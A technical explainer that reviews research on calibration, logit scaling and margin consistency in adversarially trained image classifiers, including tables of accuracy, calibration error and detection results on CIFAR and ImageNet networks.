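Temperature scaling can't produce differences like these between standard and robust networks. With two classes, it never changes how images rank by confidence, and with ten, it usually changes the ranking only slightly. Adversarial training must therefore do more to confidence than shrink the logits. But on unmodified images, the standard networks' confidence predicted errors better than the robust networks' did.

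Two design changes, a modified pooling layer and a learned activation function, were associated with high confidence in correct predictions and lower confidence in errors. Pooling layers reduce the resolution of the image as it passes through the network, and the modified version removes high frequencies that would otherwise distort the result. Activation functions transform each unit's output. Almost all the networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, while the learned function takes its shape during training. But the networks also differ in how they were trained, and only one robust network used an activation function other than ReLU. On images with ordinary corruptions such as fog, the two changes made hardly any difference.

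### Lower overconfidence and good calibration

Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident by this measure. But dividing a standard network's logits by 100 would also lower its overconfidence, while leaving its robust accuracy at zero. It would also make the network badly underconfident, so low overconfidence isn't the same as good calibration.

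The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, then average the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. For unmodified CIFAR-10 images, Grabinski and colleagues report averages of 0.67 for standard networks and 0.19 for robust ones. A value of 0.67 is too high to be an ordinary calibration error for overconfident networks, because confidence can't exceed 100% and even the least accurate network, at 76%, can be overconfident by at most 0.24. They may have used a variant that gives more weight to the worst bins. They conclude that robust networks aren't always better calibrated, especially on unmodified images.

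Chiron and colleagues also report a signed error, which is positive for overconfident networks. Adding it to the accuracy gives the mean confidence in the table below. The networks are CIFAR-10 classifiers. AutoAttack's perturbations are limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, so the results aren't comparable with those at 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | AutoAttack accuracy |
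|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0% | 97.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Label smoothing | 93.1% | 88.3% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.0% | 94.6% | 7.7% | 61.9% |

The adversarially trained network was less confident than the standard one but more overconfident, because its accuracy had fallen further than its confidence. The label-smoothed network was the least confident of the three and had almost no robustness.

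Overconfidence on unmodified images is slightly surprising, since adversarial training rewards confidence that matches the lower accuracy on attacked images. This network trained for 200 epochs, so the cause may be overfitting, which can enlarge logit gaps late in training.

Some robust networks are underconfident. Grabinski and colleagues identify two designs with unusually low confidence, one that combines three networks and one that normalises both the features and the weights that produce the logits. If the second design's logits are plain cosines between −1 and 1, a ten-class network's confidence can't exceed 45%. The low confidence came from the designs, since both had it with either adversarial or standard training. Only adversarial training made them robust, with robust accuracies of 51.6% and 53.7%, compared with zero for both after standard training.

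### Scale during training

Changing the scale before training has different effects from changing it afterward, because the training loss depends on the scale. Suppose a two-class network classifies two images correctly, with gaps of 1 and 4. The gradient of the loss with respect to each gap is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is 0.27 for the first image and 0.018 for the second, so the first has 15 times as much influence. If a temperature of 2 halves both gaps, the ratio is only about 3. Training then gives relatively more weight to images that the network already gets right by a wide margin.

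In adversarial training, the logit scale also affects the perturbations, since PGD uses the same loss. If the logits became large enough to stall the attack, the network would train on barely altered images.

Raina and colleagues tested a training temperature of 200 on their film-review classifier. Accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 21.4% to 31.5%, while accuracy on unmodified reviews fell by one point. They calibrated the networks before attacking them, so the gain isn't the illusion described above. They suggest that the high temperature pushes the logits further apart, which makes the decision harder to change. But larger gaps help only if the logits' sensitivity to input changes doesn't grow by the same factor, so they can't be the whole explanation. The researchers leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

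LiST, short for Lipschitz Scaling Training, uses calibration to decide how sensitive a network should be. Chiron and colleagues build the network from layers with a fixed maximum stretch, which together give it an upper limit $L$ on its Lipschitz constant. After every epoch, they find the best temperature $T$ on a tenth of the training images, which they hold out for this purpose, and update the limit:

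$$L_{\text{new}} = L/T.$$

If the limit $L$ is 40 and the best temperature is 1.25, the network is overconfident and the new limit is 32. If the network is underconfident, the limit rises. Training continues until $L$ settles, which takes about 2,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, and then runs for another 100 epochs with $L$ fixed and the held-out images included. Starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same limit, about 35.

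The next table compares LiST with networks whose limit stayed fixed. The offset is a number subtracted from the correct logit in the training loss, which forces the network to give that logit a larger lead. The guaranteed accuracy is for a smaller distance (36/255, or about 0.14) than the accuracy under AutoAttack, so it can be higher.

| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | AutoAttack accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
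|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 1$ | 63.1% | 40.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| $L = 4$ | 78.2% | 64.7% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| $L = 32$ | 86.7% | 88.2% | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| $L = 128$ | 88.6% | 94.1% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 86.4% | 0.8% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 77.0% | 1.2% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

These are averages over three runs. A second set of results for LiST without the offset is worse, with a calibration error of 1.3% and a guaranteed accuracy of about 26%. Chiron and colleagues don't explain the difference. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, LiST's final calibration errors were 1.6% and 2.1%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 21% on both.

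Scaling the logits after training has a different effect from training with a larger $L$. For the network with $L = 1$, multiplying the logits by about 1.85 after training gives the best calibration but leaves accuracy at 63.1%, and at 47.5% under AutoAttack. Training with $L$ near 32 also gives good calibration, but the resulting network is 24 points more accurate and somewhat less robust.

Among these networks, confidence rises steadily with $L$, but robustness is highest at $L = 4$, because the most tightly limited network makes too many errors even without an attack. Calibration doesn't determine robustness either, since the two LiST networks are both well calibrated but their accuracy under AutoAttack differs by ten points.

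Across the two tables, networks with similar mean confidence differ widely in robustness. The label-smoothed network and the one with $L = 32$ both have a mean confidence of about 88%, but their accuracies under AutoAttack are 0.6% and 41.9%. The adversarially trained network and the one with $L = 128$ both have a mean confidence of about 94%, but their AutoAttack accuracies differ by 29 points.

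The adversarially trained network is also more robust under AutoAttack than either LiST network, and at least as accurate on unmodified images. Temperature scaling could reduce the adversarially trained network's calibration error without changing its 61.9%, but Chiron and colleagues compared all the networks without it. LiST's clearer advantage is its guarantee, which ordinary adversarial training doesn't provide.

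## Whether a logit gap shows which inputs are robust

Adversarially trained networks have smaller logit gaps than standard ones, but within one adversarially trained network, images with larger gaps are usually harder to attack. These findings are compatible because a gap of the same size can correspond to different levels of robustness in different networks.

Dividing the logit gap by the gradient gap removes the conflict. The two invented classifiers from earlier have gradient gaps of 800 and 40, and for simplicity we assume each gap is constant across images.

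| Classifier | Image | Logit gap | Gradient gap | Estimated input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 800 | 0.005 |
| A | 2 | 16 | 800 | 0.02 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.02 |
| B | 2 | 3.2 | 40 | 0.08 |

In both classifiers, the second image has the larger logit gap and needs the larger perturbation. A's logit gaps are five times B's, but its gradient gaps are twenty times B's, so A is easier to fool on both images. Under the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031, only B's second image is safe.

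In real networks, the gradient gap varies from image to image. If B had a third image with a logit gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 200, an attacker would need a perturbation of only 0.02, even though this image has B's largest logit gap. Only measurements can show how often this happens.

### Robust accuracy by gap size

Seguin and colleagues plotted accuracy under attack against the logit gap for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Images with small gaps were not robust, and a large gap was a strong sign that the network would still classify the image correctly under attack. In standard networks, a large gap did not indicate robustness, since the attack succeeded on every image.

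Part of the rise probably reflects ordinary accuracy. Accuracy under attack counts an image as a failure if the network was wrong before the attack. These networks mislabel about a quarter of unmodified test images, and networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong. The input margin avoids this problem because it measures the distance to any change of prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right.

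### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues introduced the term margin consistency for a network whose logit gaps and input margins put all inputs in the same order. With $d_{\text{in}}$ for the input margin and $d_{\text{out}}$ for the logit gap, the condition is

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$$

for every pair of inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. The two quantities don't have to be proportional, as long as one always rises with the other.

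Using the logit gap in place of the input margin saves time, because the gap can be computed directly from the prediction's logits, whereas estimating the margin takes an attack with many steps. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that this substitution works at every perturbation limit if and only if the network is margin-consistent, meaning that for each limit $\epsilon$ some gap threshold $\lambda$ perfectly separates the non-robust images, whose input margin is at most $\epsilon$, from the robust ones.

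To prove the first part for any finite set of images and limit $\epsilon$, let $\lambda$ be the logit gap of the non-robust image with the largest input margin. Every other non-robust image has an input margin no larger than that, so by consistency its gap is at most $\lambda$. Every robust image has a larger input margin, so its gap is above $\lambda$.

For the converse, suppose the order fails for some pair. For example, one image has a gap of 2 and an input margin of 0.05, and another has a gap of 3 and an input margin of 0.01. At a limit of 0.01, only the second image is non-robust. A threshold must be at least 3 to flag it, but then it also flags the first image, which is robust. The published proof does not account for pairs with equal input margins but different gaps, which violate the definition without preventing separation. Such ties make little difference in practice.

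The theorem concerns all limits at once. At a single limit, such as 8/255, a threshold can separate robust images from the rest perfectly even if ranking the robust images by gap gives the wrong order. "Robust" here means only that the prediction is stable, so the classifier can still be wrong about a robust image.

### Tests on 32 robust networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. Most came from RobustBench, and the researchers trained a few ResNet-18 networks themselves. They estimated the input margins of all 10,000 test images with FAB, without limiting the size of the perturbation.

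They compared the two orderings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for perfect margin consistency and 0 when the orderings are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks, so the gap put roughly 84% to 92% of pairs in the right order.

They then used the logit gap to detect images that are non-robust at 8/255. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen non-robust image has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen robust one. The false alarms are the share of robust images flagged when the threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the non-robust ones.

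| Network | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, highest correlation | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 0.73 | 96.9% | 17.9% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-100, highest correlation | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100, least robust | 0.83 | 96.6% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
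| CIFAR-10, DyART | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 41.4% |

Even in the best case, a detector that misses one non-robust image in twenty also wrongly flags about one robust image in eight. This is accurate enough to choose which images to check with a slower method, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image.

The strength of the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy. The least robust network in the study had a correlation of 0.83, and the most robust had 0.73.

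Similar correlations appeared in other settings. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 4/255, five robust networks had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78. Ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist perturbations of limited Euclidean length had correlations of 0.66 to 0.80.

### The two exceptions

The networks in the last two rows of the table come from methods that aim directly at larger input margins. Ding and colleagues proposed MMA in 2020, and Xu and colleagues proposed DyART, or Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, in 2023. As Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) explain in *Does simple trump complex?*, DyART estimates each image's distance $R$ to the decision boundary with FAB and adds a penalty of

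$$\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}$$

for correctly classified images whose distance is below a chosen minimum, where $\alpha$ controls how quickly the penalty falls. This term rewards the network for moving the boundary away from an image, whether or not the logit gap grows as well. That may be why the gaps are a poor guide to distance in these networks.

It can't be a full explanation, because Ding and colleagues' network for Euclidean perturbations had a correlation of 0.66, the lowest of its group but far above 0.28. A network trained on input margins can therefore have fairly good margin consistency, and it remains unclear what went wrong in the ℓ∞ version.

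Ngnawé and colleagues found that the information was still present in both networks' features, the outputs of the second-to-last layer, from which the last layer computes the logits. They trained a small five-layer network to predict an image's input margin from these features, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated by attack, and called the prediction a pseudo-margin. Replacing the logit gap with the pseudo-margin raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA and cut the false alarms from 82.6% to 51.1%. For DyART, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.62 and the false alarms fell from 83.4% to 33.0%. Both networks still did worse than most others do with the plain logit gap.

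### Why low sensitivity doesn't guarantee the right order

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that a network is margin-consistent, because the constant only sets an upper limit on the logit gap at a given distance from the decision boundary. If the constant is 40, two images with input margins of 0.01 and 0.05 can have gaps of at most 0.4 and 2. Their gaps could then be 0.3 and 0.2, so the image closer to the boundary would have the larger gap.

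Ranking images correctly by their gaps also requires a lower limit on the gap, so that images far from the boundary have large gaps. If every image's gap is between $a$ and $b$ times its input margin, the gaps correctly rank any two images whose input margins differ by more than a factor of $b/a$. With $a = 20$ and $b = 40$, for example, an image more than twice as far from the boundary as another always has the larger gap, but images at more similar distances can be ranked in the wrong order.

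Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that robust networks come close to meeting such a condition because of how they transform images into features. Since the last layer is linear, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is flat in the space of features, and a feature vector's distance from it is exactly

$$\frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|},$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. If the denominator is about the same for every pair of classes, the logit gap is proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary. In the networks they checked, replacing the gap with the exact distance changed the Kendall correlation by at most 0.04, so unequal weights don't explain the two exceptions either.

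To get from distances between features back to distances between pixels, they hypothesize that the earlier layers act locally as an isometry, a map that preserves distances up to a constant factor. These layers would then map the boundary point nearest to an image to the boundary point nearest to its features, and the two distances would be proportional. A network that compresses thousands of pixel values into far fewer features can't preserve every distance, so the hypothesis requires this only for directions that lead straight to the boundary. The constant factor must also be similar for different images, or their order by distance to the boundary could still change.

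As evidence, Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distance between each image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit gap. The hypothesis predicts these correlations, but a much looser relationship could also produce them.

### Choosing training images by their gaps

If small gaps identify vulnerable images, adversarial training could save time by attacking only those. In 2025, Ye, Wang and Bhandare proposed ranking the training images by true-class margin and training on attacked versions of a selected subset. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) compared this method with their own in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. Their method slightly alters each image, for example by shifting or flipping it, and computes a stability score by dividing the change in the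 logits by the change in the pixels. It then attacks the images with the highest scores during training.

The table gives accuracy under fifty-step PGD when each method selects 20% of the images in every batch.

| Dataset | All images attacked | Random 20% | 20% chosen by margin | 20% chosen by stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.86% | 91.82% | 91.60% | 93.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.09% | 31.95% | 31.92% | 38.49% |
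| CIFAR-100 | 14.21% | 10.22% | 12.83% | 18.27% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.81% | 8.79% | 5.85% | 12.90% |

Choosing by margin clearly beat random choice only on CIFAR-100, and it did worse than random choice on Tiny-ImageNet. This may be because selection starts before the network is robust, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency only in robust networks that had finished training.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. Asante and colleagues used only PGD attacks, and the accuracy of their fully adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached under a twenty-step attack with a larger network. On CIFAR-10, margin-based selection also took about five times as long as attacking every image, although computing a margin needs only one pass through the network. This suggests that their version of the method was inefficient and may not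 have been a fair test.

Asante and colleagues also prove that a large margin doesn't imply stability. Their example is a two-class network whose logits at $x$ are

$$f_1(x) = A - n\langle x - x_0, u\rangle, \qquad f_2(x) = 0,$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1. The margin at $x_0$ is $A$, and the first logit falls by $n$ for each unit of distance in the direction $u$. Both numbers can be as large as one likes, so an image can have a huge margin and yet be very close to the boundary, at a distance of $A/n$.

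But this network has the same slope everywhere. The distance of any image from the boundary is its logit gap divided by $n$, so the gap ranks all images perfectly by distance, and the network is margin-consistent. The example shows that the same gap can correspond to different distances from the boundary in two networks with different slopes. It doesn't show that gaps rank images wrongly within one network, which would require the slope to differ from image to image.

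Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, also use gaps in training, giving more weight to microscope slides of lung tumours with small gaps. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but these measure agreement between features and logits. They don't involve input margins, so they can't be compared with the correlations of Ngnawé and colleagues.

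### When the gap is enough on unmodified images

An alternative to measuring the gap is to alter an image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether this is worth the extra work. They used six mild changes, such as rotating the image by two degrees, blurring it or adding a little noise. None of their networks was adversarially trained, and they mainly studied how to identify wrong predictions.

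They prove that a change can alter the prediction only if the logit gap is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the Euclidean distance the logits move. In the convolutional networks they tested, this distance was almost unrelated to the gap, with a correlation of −0.02. The images whose predictions changed were therefore mostly those with small gaps, and the gap alone could rank images by robustness.

Repeating the prediction on altered images added almost nothing. The logit gap on unmodified images separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 0.874. A score based on the six altered versions reached 0.819 and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

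Kalita and Singh also turned the inequality into a guarantee. They measured how far the six changes move the logits on 1,000 unlabelled images and set a gap threshold from the results. For a new image from the same source, the chance that its gap passes the threshold and its prediction still changes is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. Across 84 runs at that level, the highest observed rate was 0.3%. But only 23% of images passed on average, and for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 only 1.2% did. The guarantee covers only these six changes, not the worst perturbation an attacker could find.

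### Attacks aimed at the gap

Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency on ordinary test images. They also checked the adversarial examples that FAB found, and the gaps were far below the detection thresholds. In their ResNet-18 trained with plain adversarial training, 99% of these gaps were below 0.06, while the threshold was 11.04. But FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, so its adversarial examples lie almost on the decision boundary, where the gap is zero by definition. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would use the rest of the permitted perturbation to move past the boundary and widen the gap in favor of the wrong class.

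PGD has a similar effect, although it isn't designed to avoid detection, because it keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 standard CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and checked whether low softmax confidence identified the attacked images. The AUROC was 0.37 with a perturbation limit of 2/255, 0.11 at 4/255 and 0.02 at 8/255. At the largest limit, an attacked image almost always had higher confidence than an unmodified one, so a detector that flags low confidence would have missed nearly all attacks.

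Checking altered versions of each image worked better, with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255, but only against attackers who ignored the detector. When the attacker also tried to keep the prediction stable under the six changes, the AUROC at 4/255 fell from 0.81 to as low as 0.09. However, only 6% of those attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% when the attacker ignored the detector. Kalita and Singh didn't test an attack on the logit gap itself, or any adversarially trained network.

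In principle, a network that was margin-consistent on all inputs would withstand such attacks. The original image is within $\epsilon$ of its attacked copy and has a different predicted class, so the copy's input margin is at most $\epsilon$. A perfect gap threshold would therefore flag the copy, however the attacker made it. Ngnawé and colleagues leave to future research whether logit gaps still rank images by input margin when an attacker chooses the images to break that ranking.

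*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes a detector that doesn't rely on the ordering. On the original image, the attacker's wrong class has no lead over the others. If logit differences can't change by more than $K$ per unit of distance, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can give the wrong class a lead of at most $K\epsilon$. The detector refuses every image with a gap of $K\epsilon$ or less, so it catches every successful attack of size $\epsilon$ or less, including attacks aimed at the detector itself. But it also refuses harmless images with small gaps.

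This guarantee requires a valid value of $K$, which is available only for specially built networks. For ordinary networks, the detector uses a local estimate. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it rejected every attack the researchers tried, but the formal guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of them. With a standard network at the setting described earlier, the detector also rejected most harmless images, which makes catching every attack less impressive.

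### Neural collapse

The ordering could also fail if a network trains for too long after it classifies all its training images correctly. The features of images in the same class then tend to move towards the class average, a process called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images in a class would have the same features and the same logit gap, so no threshold on the gap could separate the images closer to the decision boundary from those farther away.

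Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that neural collapse may limit margin consistency, but they don't test this. They point out that the collapse is never complete in practice, and that the remaining differences between an image's features and the average for its class may carry the information about its input margin. Sabouri Rad and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that neural collapse threatens margin consistency, and they change their training loss to counter it. They don't measure the effect on input margins.

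The collapse would probably first affect methods that choose training images by their gaps, because it concerns training images. The gaps on training and test images also diverge late in adversarial training, so a ranking that still works on test images might be of little use for the training set.

### Comparing one network with another

Ngnawé and colleagues found detection thresholds that differ greatly between networks. The table gives the logit gap below which 95% of the non-robust images fall, for five CIFAR-10 networks at the same limit of 8/255.

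| Network | Gap threshold | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, highest correlation | 1.20 | 51.1% |
| Wide ResNet, most robust | 2.02 | 67.7% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 2.87 | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.06 | 49.3% |
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 11.04 | 36.9% |

An image with a gap of 4 would be classed as robust in the first three networks and vulnerable in the other two. The first and last networks share a basic design, yet someone comparing them by their gaps alone could easily mistake the less robust one for the more robust one.

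Dividing all of the last network's logits by 9.2 would lower its threshold to 1.20, the same as the first network's, without making the network more robust. The Kendall correlation and the detection scores would not change, since they depend only on the order of the images. But a network can have a high correlation without being robust. The CIFAR-100 network has a correlation of 0.83 and a robust accuracy of 19%.

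Gaps can still help estimate a network's robust accuracy once someone has measured how they relate to distance in that network. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen test images, used the results to set a gap threshold, and counted the correctly classified images in the full test set with gaps above it. The estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for the strongly margin-consistent networks, but not for MMA and DyART. Researchers must repeat the attacks for every new network to relate its gaps to distances in pixel values.
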